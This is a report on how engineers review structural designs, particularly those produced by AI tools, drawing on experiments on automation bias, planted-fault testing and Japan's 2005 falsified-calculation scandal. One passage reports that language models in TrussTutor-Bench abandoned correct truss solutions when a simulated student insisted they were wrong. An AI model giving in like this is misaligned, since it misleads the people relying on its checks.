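The experiment did not include anyone reviewing a finished design, so applying its results to reviewers is an inference. A finished design comes with one set of results and nothing to compare them with. If an AI agent supplies several versions, they may differ in layout, columns and beams at once. Reviewers are therefore closer to the group in which one engineer in 27 found the mistake. But reviewers are looking for errors, while the participants were trying to hit a target, and reviewers have the brief and drawings as well as the results, so the one-in-27 figure is not an estimate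 of how often structural reviewers find errors.

A reviewer with access to the model can still make the simple comparisons that helped the first group. For example, the reviewer could stiffen the columns of a frame and change nothing else. If the ends of the beams can rotate freely, the bending moment at midspan under the floor load should stay the same. If the beams are rigidly joined to the columns in the model by mistake, that moment will normally fall, which gives the reviewer a reason to check the joints. This takes a few minutes but requires the model itself, not just a printed report.

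### Simulations of checking in a design office

Researchers can't let real buildings be built with planted errors, so much of the work on checking uses simulation. *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014) simulated the design of a concrete beam in an office building. The simulation divided the work into basic tasks, such as consulting the code, calculating a value and communicating a result. Each task had a range of possible error sizes and a probability of error that depended on how much thought the task required.

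In this model, the designer repeats the work if a result falls outside the limits they consider realistic, and a supervisor can also send it back. After two repeats, the process continues even if the value is still wrong. With no checking, 78% of the simulated designs had no error in the amount of steel in the top of the beam. Self-checking raised this to 85%, and adding a supervisor raised it to 89%.

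These percentages come from a model and were not measured in any office. De Haan and colleagues call the underlying error probabilities quite subjective and say that the results are useful only for comparing one process with another. Compared with self-checking alone, adding supervision modestly reduced the number of faulty designs, from 15 to 11 in every hundred. It had a larger effect on safety, cutting the simulated probability of structural failure to between a third and a fifth of its value, because it removed nearly all the designs with the greatest shortage of steel. In an earlier version of the work, *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering* (2012), de Haan put the reduction at a factor of 2.4 to 4.0.

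In the model, designers' experience raised the share of error-free designs from 89% to 92%, but it did not reduce the errors that left the beam with much too little steel. The researchers suggest that the beam was too simple for experience to matter much, and that the results would differ for a more complicated design.

Stewart and Melchers had earlier simulated checks on a steel rafter in *Error control in member design*. Checks with an efficiency between 0.6 and 0.9 improved reliability the most, and two separate checks were often sufficient to eliminate almost all failures caused by human error. The efficiency range comes from the simulation, not from measuring how many errors engineers detect, and real checks may fall below it.

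### What newer studies have asked

Recent research mostly addresses other questions. Ren and colleagues reviewed 216 publications on human error and structural safety and found that the subject received little attention in the 2000s, after receiving more in the 1980s and 1990s. Newer studies more often examine the causes of errors, such as poor planning or too little money for checking. The design-checking studies in the review are mainly mathematical models and simulations, some of which still rely on the Australian surveys.

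Hanson (2021) interviewed 35 structural engineers for *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results* and compiled 145 pieces of information about errors and how engineers notice them. This information is useful for training reviewers, but interviews cannot give a detection rate because people can describe only the errors they eventually found.

There also seems to be little published evidence on how much competent engineers' designs differ when they start from the same brief. An independent checker needs such a figure to decide whether a difference between two models is an error or a reasonable difference of judgement. STRUCTURE magazine's rule uses a practitioner's limits of 10% and 20%. Narrower limits would make reviewers investigate many harmless differences, while wider ones would let more real errors pass.

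### What a detection rate achieves

Even a rough detection rate lets a firm estimate how useful a check is. In a hypothetical example, a firm reviews 1,000 designs, 100 of which contain one serious error each. A reviewer with a detection rate of 70% finds 70 of the errors and rejects those designs. The firm accepts the other 930, of which 30 (3.2%) still have a serious error. If the reviewer hurries and finds only 40% of the errors, the firm accepts 960 designs, of which 60 (6.3%) are faulty.

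A second check can then cover the designs that passed the first. It is fully independent if the errors the first checker missed are no harder than others for the second to find. If the second check is fully independent and also detects 70% of errors, it finds 21 of the remaining 30. That leaves 9 faulty designs among 909, or 1.0%.

This is often untrue. Suppose neither checker can see 20 of the 30 errors, perhaps because both worked from the same mistaken design document. The second checker catches 7 of the other 10, which leaves 23 faulty designs among 923, or 2.5%.

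| Checking | Faulty designs accepted | All designs accepted | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| One hurried check (40%) | 60 | 960 | 6.3% |
| One fuller check (70%) | 30 | 930 | 3.2% |
| Two checks with a shared blind spot | 23 | 923 | 2.5% |
| Two fully independent checks | 9 | 909 | 1.0% |

In general, let p be the share of designs that start with a serious error, and m the share of those errors that survive all the checking. The share of accepted designs that are faulty is

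pm / (1 − p + pm).

For one check with detection rate d, m is 1 − d. For two independent checks with rates d₁ and d₂, it is (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂). If the second checker is blind to a share c of the errors that the first one missed, and finds a share d₂ of the others, then

m = (1 − d₁)[c + (1 − c)(1 − d₂)].

In the example, c is two thirds, so m is 0.3 × (0.667 + 0.333 × 0.3), or 0.23.

The formula assumes that reviewers never reject a sound design and that rejected designs do not come back. If the firm corrects the 70 rejected designs and accepts them, the faulty share after one 70% check is 30 in 1,000, or 3.0%, so the second assumption makes little difference as long as the corrections are right.

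The quality of the designs before review makes a much larger difference. If 300 of the 1,000 designs start with a serious error, the same 70% detection rate leaves 90 faulty designs among the 790 that pass, or 11.4%. That is a higher share than in the original batch before any check. To judge its review, a firm that switches to an AI design tool therefore needs to know both the detection rate and how often the tool makes serious errors, and on what kinds of building.

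The speed of AI design can lower the detection rate by pressing firms to spend less time checking each design. In the earlier hypothetical example of a checker with a blind spot, one hour of checking found 40% of the errors and three hours found 70%. With 1,000 hours available, the firm could review all 1,000 designs for an hour each and accept 60 faulty ones, or review 333 of them for three hours each and accept about 10. The second option leaves two thirds of the designs unused, which a firm that has paid for a fast design tool may not want.

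### When both checkers miss the same error

Common-mode errors limit how much extra checking can help. In the example with the shared blind spot, 20 faulty designs would remain even if the second checker found every error visible to them. A third and a fourth checker with the same blind spot would not reduce that number. If the second checker instead used different assumptions and was blind to only 10 of the 30 errors, finding 70% of the other 20 would leave 16 faulty designs, fewer than a perfect search with the original blind spot.

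Researchers recognised early that checks might not be independent. In *Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability*, Nessim and Jordaan treated checking as repeated trials but replaced the usual assumption of independence. In practice, nobody knows c, the share of missed errors that the next checker cannot see either. For an AI-generated design, c probably depends on whether the reviewer starts from the agent's model or from the brief, and on whether the checking tool and the design tool share an underlying language model.

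Comparing two checkers' lists of errors does not reveal how many errors are invisible to both. Suppose that two people separately check the same designs, that each finds 70 errors, and that 49 errors appear on both lists. If the checks are independent, the second person found 49 of the first person's 70 errors, or 70%, which suggests that there were 100 errors in all. If instead 20 of the 100 errors are invisible to both people, each has found 70 of the 80 visible ones, and about 61 errors will appear on both lists. The same calculation then gives a total of about 80, which leaves out the 20 errors that neither person can find, the most dangerous ones for this pair of checkers.

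A firm could learn more by repeating Stewart and Melchers' experiment with its own engineers, planting errors in AI-generated designs before they review them. The errors should include wrong supports and missing loads as well as arithmetic errors. Someone outside the review team should choose them, preferably from faults the design tool has produced. The firm would have to remove every planted error before anyone sealed the drawings.

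## Experiments on people reviewing AI output

The engineers in Stewart and Melchers' surveys checked other people's calculations. Designs from an AI tool that is nearly always right may be harder to check, because the reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be sound. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by giving structural engineers the same faulty design under a colleague's name and under an AI's. The closest evidence comes from studies of engineering students who marked a chatbot's solutions and physicians who received wrong advice from an AI system.

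### Why people stop checking a reliable machine

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission when they act on wrong output. A reviewer who never thinks about drifting snow because the agent's report doesn't mention it has made an error of omission. Accepting 53.3 kNm for a beam whose ends can rotate is an error of commission. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a talk on nuclear safety review, Stein (2026) warned that reviewers may treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, when the system may be unable to detect the problem.

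Reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare. A reviewer who has opened forty AI-generated designs and found nothing serious will probably check the forty-first less carefully. Similarly, in visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

A better tool can therefore make review less effective without making the buildings less safe. In the earlier hypothetical firm, 100 of 1,000 designs had a serious error, and a reviewer who found 70% of the faulty designs let through 30. Suppose a new tool makes 20 faulty designs in 1,000, but the reviewer relaxes and finds 30% of them. The firm then accepts 14 faulty designs instead of 30. But at three hours a design, finding each error now takes 500 hours of review instead of 43, and a manager might well conclude that the review is a waste of money.

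People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Researchers measure it by the weight of advice,

w = (F − I) / (A − I),

where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. If an engineer estimates a moment of 80 kNm, sees the AI's 53.3 and settles on 66.7, the weight is 0.5.

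Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction shown. The prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier judgement did. Averaging the two judgements is often sensible for a percentage that nobody can read off exactly, but it is a poor way to decide whether a beam's ends are fixed or free to rotate. If the ends can rotate and the moment is 80 kNm, a steel beam sized for a value halfway between that and the lower fixed-end moment is a sixth short of the strength it needs.

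Fluent writing may make errors harder to catch. *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) describes a 2024 programming study in which participants missed the errors in a chatbot's answers in nearly 40% of cases. They often preferred the chatbot's explanations to correct human ones because the writing was clear and sounded professional.

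In August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues published an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses of skin conditions. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that these explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for bad advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. An engineer reviewing a familiar kind of frame is presumably more like the physicians, but may be closer to the students when reviewing an unfamiliar structure.

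### Engineering students marking a chatbot's work

In *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) based an exam question on ChatGPT's mistakes for a Georgia Tech course on electric power systems. In 2023, the students received a GPT-4 solution with nearly a dozen significant errors, including a value wrong by three orders of magnitude. Of 28 students, 21 found all or nearly all of the errors.

In 2025, a new class received a solution to a similar problem from a later model, o1. It had only three errors, and most of the arithmetic was right. The main fault was in the approach. The task was to minimize the circuit's worst mismatch as demand varied, but o1 matched the circuit perfectly at the two extremes of demand, which left a large mismatch in the middle. A better choice would have halved the worst mismatch. Only 11 of 30 students found all three errors, and seven found none. One student worked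 through the problem before looking at the chatbot's solution, got the same wrong answer, and did not know what to do next.

The comparison suggests that errors become harder to find as models improve and their mistakes shift from crude slips like GPT-4's to sound arithmetic based on a mistaken premise, as in the beam with wrongly fixed ends. It doesn't isolate the effect of trust in AI, because the two classes had different problems and neither marked a human's solution.

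Deutsch and Oca found that engineering students at Duke University were, if anything, too suspicious of AI output. They showed 38 students four GPT-5.1 solutions to basic questions in mechanics and electromagnetism, two of them wrong. The students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions but rejected 21.1% of the right ones. The survey had asked them about their ability to detect AI hallucinations, so they knew what to look for, and half the solutions were wrong. An engineer using a tool that gets one design in fifty wrong would have neither reason to be suspicious. In a design office, a reviewer who rejects a sound design also wastes time and may replace it with a worse one.

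### Physicians who received wrong advice

The closest experiments with qualified professionals are in medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group whose recommendations had no inserted errors scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

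*Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which tested how radiologists handle a system's suggestions after it has earned some trust. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the later errors.

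Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so some of the loss comes from the absence of useful help. That part of the loss does not show that a flawed AI is worse than none. However, the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below baseline.

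*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured the help and harm from AI answers more directly. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. The AI's errors were ones it made itself, not ones planted by the researchers, and it was wrong about one time in eight on the questions that three physicians rated. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

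When the AI was wrong, physicians who had been right were much more likely to change their answer if a cited source seemed to support the AI. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only eight of 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so the supported cases may also have been the more confusing ones. The finding is still relevant to structural reports, which are full of clause numbers. Confirming that a clause exists, as IStructE advises, would not be enough. The reviewer also has to read the clause and decide whether it applies to the member being checked.

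### How far these results apply to engineers

A structural reviewer has some advantages over a physician judging a written case. The review may last hours, and a calculation can give a definite answer to many questions. Some experiments also had the AI err far more often than a good design tool would. The frequent errors could have made participants more vigilant than reviewers in an office would be, but they also gave participants more chances to be misled.

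The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own work, too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI explanations, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their usual job. All four that found no bias used experts on suitable tasks. The physician experiments show that experts are also susceptible, but estimates from online participants would probably overstate the bias of a conscientious engineer. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI prediction about 7% of the time, within the 6% to 11% range found in earlier medical studies.

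Review is also only one part of how people and AI perform together. In *AutoAnalysis*, the largest recent synthesis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. They report each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35.

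Adding a person to an AI often lowers performance on tasks where the AI alone already did better than the person. This doesn't justify leaving the engineer out, because the studies cover many tasks besides error detection and measure average performance, while a structural reviewer is there to catch the rare error that could bring a building down. Results also varied widely between studies. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the three researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage.

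Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises, found that the combination beat both the person and the AI when the person was the stronger of the two. For a building, this favours having the engineer make the decisions that depend on knowing the site and the real connections, and having the software calculate the forces.

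### Remedies for passive review

The most obvious remedy is for reviewers to form their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. But *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 American physicians, found no significant difference overall between the two orders. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%.

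These results are compatible. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI did at least as well alone as the physicians did with it, so deferring to it did no harm. Answering first gives reviewers some protection against a bad recommendation, at the risk of making less use of a good one. That risk is worth taking when a missed error could cause a collapse. For a frame, the reviewer would list the loads and do the rough hand calculations before opening the agent's report. This won't catch every error. The Georgia Tech student independently reached the same wrong answer as the chatbot, and in Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who had committed themselves to a right answer still gave it up in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong.

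Explanations are a limited safeguard against AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but that average includes the cases where the AI was right. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. An agent that modelled a beam's ends as fixed can explain fluently why wL²/12 is the right formula for fixed ends, but the reviewer needs to know why the ends are fixed and which drawing shows it.

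General warnings seem to do little on their own. The physicians in Pakistan had spent part of their 20 hours of training learning to evaluate AI output critically, and the errors still misled them. There was no untrained group to show how much worse they might have done without it. A warning about a particular answer looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, in which three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the chatbot's usual accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating, averaged from three language models of different families, with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without the cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

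The trial can't separate the effect of the rating from that of the general accuracy figure. A structural version would also need models that make different mistakes. If all three models treated an ambiguous support as fixed, the light would be green, and the reviewer might look less closely than with no light.

An AI that checks the work of another AI, or of the engineer, may also be influenced by the answer it is checking. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI was told to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on trusses and had a simulated student insist that correct work was wrong. The models gave in on between 1.6% and 50% of the problems they had solved correctly. An engineer who wants a second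 opinion from an AI should therefore give it the brief and the drawings but not the expected result.

Some systems express low confidence by withholding an answer or offering two. In a diagnostic experiment, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some predictions reduced the harm from wrong ones, but clinicians then missed more of the conditions that were present. This is Stein's problem of silence again, so a design tool that withholds a check should show prominently that it has done so. On questions where the model had low confidence, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people the model's two most likely answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's answer was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

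*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 participants in which a different reward scheme significantly reduced overreliance on AI. Such rewards differ from the threat of losing a licence, which is severe but so unlikely on any one day that it may hardly affect how carefully an engineer reviews a design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with. A firm that judges its reviewers by how many designs they clear each week rewards speed rather than careful review, even if they could lose their licences for sealing a flawed design.

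Reviewers probably need more time, but time alone is probably not enough. Time pressure made the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study rely more on the AI and left their answers further from the truth when it misled them, though it did not make them give up right answers more often. People also defer more when an answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Extra time is therefore likely to help more if reviewers also have the structural model, which makes the answers easier to verify.

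### Planting faults in the review queue

With all these remedies, a firm still doesn't know how many errors its reviewers miss. To measure how often their screeners miss weapons, airports use software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The screener either stops the bag or lets it through, and the software then reveals the false image and records the result. Over thousands of bags, the airport learns each screener's detection rate, and the screeners see enough weapon images to stay alert.

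*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom platform that inserts small, realistic bugs into the code a chatbot writes, so that students have to review and repair it.

Planting a fault in a structural design takes more care, because a crude one is easy to spot. Apostolakis and colleagues have a method that could be adapted. Their software solves a truss as a series of recorded operations, replaces one with a faulty version, and recalculates everything after it. The fault might be a reversed sign in an equation for the support forces. The file records where the error begins, so marking is automatic. In a design office, someone could model the ends of a beam as fixed, rerun the analysis, and let the agent choose the smaller section and issue matching drawings. Every document would then agree except the detail showing the real connection.

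In the same study, each of the 13 language models found at least 90.4% of the planted truss errors, and some found all of them. If an AI checker can catch almost all sign errors, a firm should run one before the human review and test its engineers on the faults it misses.

The main obstacle is the number of faults needed for a precise estimate. If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted faults, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. If they find 14 of 20, the interval is about 48% to 85%. A screener sees a bag for seconds, but a design may take three hours to review, so 50 faults in 50 separate designs would take 150 hours. Few offices could spare that much time for each engineer. A large firm could pool results across a department, or several firms that use the same tool could share a set of test designs. Putting five faults in each design would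 take less time, but faults would then be common, and reviewers might do better than they do in normal work.

An office that tests reviewers with planted faults would also have to count the sound designs they reject, because otherwise a reviewer could score 100% by rejecting everything. It should plant the faults in copies of live projects and keep those copies outside the project files, so that no planted fault could reach a contractor. Reviewers should know that the tests take place but not when, and the results would be more reliable if managers used them to improve the review and not to punish people. Lawyers may have reservations, because someone suing the firm could use a written record that a department misses three faults in ten.

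### Whether engineers lose the skill to check

A reviewer must know roughly what the right answer looks like to notice that one is wrong. Engineers have traditionally learned this by doing the first draft themselves, which AI now takes over. *Engineering judgement in the age of AI*, an opinion article for Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), argues that someone who has never checked a retaining wall by hand will struggle to spot a subtle error in an AI-generated one.

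The best experimental evidence is about learners. Apostolakis and colleagues cite a randomized trial with nearly a thousand high school students, in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved their practice work but lowered their scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that acted as a tutor and withheld direct answers largely avoided the loss. The students were learning the material for the first time, so the result applies more to graduates in their first job than to engineers with twenty years' experience. At Duke, students who used AI more often were worse at judging its solutions, though this may be because weaker students use it more. No comparable trial of practising structural engineers seems to exist.

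Because of this risk, an engineer could meet North Carolina's requirement to be capable of reproducing an AI's output without it when a firm buys the tool, and fail it five years later without noticing. Engineers' own opinions of their ability would be weak evidence. In a statics course at Boston University, 84.2% of students said they could tell whether an AI's solution was correct, but at Duke the more confident students were, if anything, slightly worse at telling. A firm could get better evidence by having each engineer design a modest frame without AI once or twice a year and comparing the result with the tool's. It would make sense for graduates to do this much more often, and before they see the AI's design.

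## Japan's falsified building calculations of 2005

For about seven years, professional reviewers in Japan approved falsified printouts from trusted software. On 17 November 2005, the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport (MLIT) announced that the earthquake calculations for 21 condominiums and hotels were false. The next day Hidetsugu Aneha, an architect who did structural calculations for other design firms, admitted falsifying them.

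The minister appointed a committee to examine the affair. According to its final report, MLIT's *構造計算書偽装問題に関する緊急調査委員会 報告書* (2006), Aneha had falsified the calculations for 98 buildings, and other designers had falsified those for eight more. Twenty-nine local governments and six private inspection companies had missed the fraud. By the end of March 2006, officials had reassessed 88 buildings with false or mistaken calculations, and 75 of them fell short of the legal minimum strength. The weakest had less than half the required resistance to sideways force. Officials feared that buildings this weak could collapse in an earthquake of "upper 5" on Japan's intensity scale, which goes up to 7. Several hundred households had to leave their homes. A court later sentenced Aneha to five years in prison, The Japan Times reported.

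### How Aneha altered the printouts

A developer in Japan needs a "building confirmation" before construction starts. A local government or, since a 1998 reform, a licensed private company checks the plans against the building code. For taller buildings, the application includes structural calculations, which designers often made with ministry-certified software.

The ministry began certifying these programs in 1977, partly to streamline reviews, as an official explained in MLIT's *第４回 構造計算書偽装問題に関する緊急調査委員会 議事録* (2006), the minutes of the committee's fourth meeting. Each program handled data and solved equations differently, so the results were hard for local officials to check. Experts tested each program on model buildings, and reviewers could then rely on the certificate for the steps between input and output. The certificate did not cover the data an engineer entered or any later changes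 to the printout.

Aneha exploited both gaps. His simplest method was to run the program twice. The first run used the proper earthquake forces and produced many error messages because the building was too weak. The second used much smaller forces and produced none. He then joined the front half of the first printout, with its correct inputs, to the back half of the second, with its error-free results.

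The ministry showed the committee an example from an 11-storey block in Funabashi, near Tokyo. The first run multiplied the earthquake forces by 1.25 and the second by 0.55. One ground-floor column carried a shear force (a force that tends to slice through it) of 849 kN in the front part of the file, but 463 kN in the strength check at the back. A reviewer who compared the two pages would have seen the mismatch without calculating anything.

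A subtler method was to slightly reduce the loads, such as the weight of the floors, before running the program, or to understate the factors that determined how strong the building had to be. A printout made this way is internally consistent, like the calculation for the beam with wrongly fixed ends, so the reviewer can find the fault only by comparing the inputs with the building. In other cases, a few columns or beams kept failing the check, and someone pasted passing values over the failing ones.

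The head of the ministry's housing bureau told the committee that Aneha's early falsifications were timid and hard to spot, while those of the last three years were extremely bold. Aneha had presumably learned from years of approvals that reviewers read little of the file.

### How review became a formality

The calculations for a ten-storey building could fill 200 to 300 pages, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation* (2005). An official at one inspection company told the paper that checking them all was impossible. The law allowed 21 days to review such a building, including its structural calculations. Private companies competed to be faster, and a construction official described speed as their selling point.

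Competition cannot be the whole explanation, because 29 local governments, which did not compete for customers, also missed the fraud. MLIT argued in a white paper that the fault lay in the review system, not in its opening to private companies. The ministry was defending its own reform, but the figures support its argument. The reform did have an unintended effect on local governments. A committee member recalled evidence from Aichi Prefecture that the authorities cut staff when applications moved to private companies, so each remaining reviewer had about as much work as before.

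By 2005 many reviewers also knew less about structures than the designers they were reviewing. In 1950, when the system began, the officials who reviewed plans often designed public buildings themselves and could teach the architects whose work they checked. Local governments later contracted out more of that design work, while structural engineering became more specialised.

The committee described both structural design and its review as a black box in its interim report, MLIT's *構造計算書偽装問題に関する緊急調査委員会 中間報告* (2006). Software had made structural calculation a job for a few specialists, and the lead architects who hired them could no longer follow it. A certified program also let someone with little skill produce a file that looked complete. Even technically trained reviewers trusted certified programs blindly and had not considered that anyone would falsify the results.

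According to MLIT's final report, a belief spread among reviewers that whatever a certified program printed must comply with the law. They rarely examined the model behind the calculation and mostly checked the form of the output. The certificate was verification that the program would calculate correctly if an engineer gave it the right data, but reviewers treated it as validation that a particular building was strong enough.

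Akira Wada, a structural engineer on the committee, said that researchers believe their own experimental results while everyone else doubts them, whereas engineers worry about the assumptions in their own computer calculations while everyone else believes the neat printout. He suggested that designers bring their drawings to the reviewer and answer questions in person. They would then have to explain, for example, why every column had the same steel.

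Some reviewers thought they were not allowed to question architects about their designs. Wada recalled that the president of eHomes, a private inspection company that had approved Aneha's work, had told the committee that his staff could not press a licensed architect further without risking a lawsuit. A ministry official replied that the ministry had never told reviewers to hold back, and that questioning strange reinforcement was the purpose of review. The interim report treats the reviewers' belief as a misunderstanding. The belief suited eHomes, which sold fast reviews, but Wada had heard much the same from former government reviewers.

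Other people had the chance to notice the fraud. The design firms that hired Aneha submitted his calculations without checking them. Some people on the building sites had doubts about the drawings but did not raise them. At least one buyer had asked a first-class architect (Japan's highest general architect's licence) to check the structure, and that architect also missed the fraud. The committee excused this, saying that hardly anyone at the time imagined such fraud.

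In about April 2004, the inspection company Japan ERI received information that cast doubt on a set of structural calculations. It judged this to be a mistake in one application and did not report it to its supervising authorities. *eHomes chief ties Japan ERI to coverup of faked quake data* (The Japan Times, 2005) reports that the president of eHomes, who had an interest in spreading the blame, accused Japan ERI of helping to hide the falsification. The committee attributed the silence to staff who did not understand what they had found and had no proper system for reporting it. On either account, Japan ERI had a clue that could have exposed Aneha more than a year earlier, but nobody used it to check his other buildings.

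### What the drawings showed

On 22 November 2005, a few days after the scandal broke, the architect Haruyasu Kawaguchi looked at one of Aneha's buildings, a condominium tower under construction in Funabashi, for a television programme. He saw from the drawings and the concrete columns that the amount of reinforcement was the same from the second floor to the tenth, and less than normal, which he described to The Japan Times as "unbelievable".

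Columns low in a building normally need more steel than those near the top because they carry all the floors above. In the ministry's Funabashi example, one line of columns had the same bars on the first, fifth and eleventh floors. An official told the committee that either the top column had far more steel than it needed or the bottom one had too little. This overview check takes a few minutes with the drawings and requires no software, but a reviewer who started from the 200-page file might never have got to it.

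However, Kawaguchi already knew that Aneha had falsified data, so his experience does not show how many reviewers would have noticed the columns during routine work. Identical reinforcement can also be legitimate. Wada pointed out that a designer might justify it by showing that stiff walls resist the earthquake. A reviewer who noticed the pattern would have had reason to question it, but would have needed a calculation to determine whether it was justified.

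Experts disagreed about how easy the fraud was to find. Aneha said an ordinary check would have stopped him, while eHomes said the falsification was too skilful for its normal screening to catch. Both had reasons for saying so, and both may have been partly right, because splicing a file leaves contradictions in it, while slightly reducing the floor loads does not.

The ministry recalculated quickly once it had a reason to. It received drawings and calculations for a few of the buildings on Friday 11 November, and staff who worked through the night had first results late on Saturday. The interim report nevertheless warned that making reviewers recalculate every building would be an overreaction.

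Recalculation could also give conflicting results, because the building code allowed several methods and some buildings that failed under the common one passed under a more detailed one. Shunsuke Otani, another engineer on the committee, questioned whether the ministry should have used the simplest method to decide who had to leave their homes. The ministry replied that it had followed the method in each application and that lives were at risk.

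### Errors in buildings that had passed review

The ministry also wanted to know how sound other designers' calculations were. *Outline of Research and Activities*, from the National Institute for Land and Infrastructure Management (NILIM), describes a survey in which academics and practising engineers checked and redid the calculations for 103 buildings from the files of private inspection companies and 389 condominiums and other buildings from across the country.

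Only about 1% of the 492 buildings, or about five, were judged not to be earthquake resistant. Roughly 75 buildings had errors in their calculations, about 24% of the first group and 13% of the second. Most errors came from models that did not match the actual conditions on points that the rules left to the designer's judgement.

This survey may matter more for AI-generated designs than Aneha's fraud does. Most of the errors were like the one in the earlier beam example, where the software correctly solves the wrong problem. Reviewers who relied heavily on certified software had missed them, and in most cases nobody seems to have intended to deceive.

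These error rates are probably higher than for ordinary buildings, because the researchers chose buildings with relatively severe design conditions. The figures show the share of accepted designs that were faulty. They don't show the reviewers' detection rate, because nobody recorded how many errors the reviewers had found and corrected before approval. The share of faulty designs was between 13% and 24% if any modelling error counts as a fault, and about 1% if only a dangerously weak building counts. The 13% to 24% range is worse than the 10% in the earlier hypothetical firm before it checked anything.

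Most of the mistaken designs were strong enough anyway, because the errors were small, were on the safe side or used up only spare capacity. This makes poor review hard to notice. A firm or city that judges its reviewers by whether the buildings stand will learn almost nothing about their work until a large earthquake.

### The second review and its delays

Parliament tightened the law, and the main changes took effect on 20 June 2007. For many larger buildings, structural experts had to carry out a second review of the calculations. A new licence for structural design followed, and a licence holder had to design such buildings or certify that they complied with the code. The ministry also introduced a new certificate for software that runs a calculation from start to finish, with safeguards against falsification. These changes fairly directly addressed the reviewers' lack of expertise and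 the splicing of printouts.

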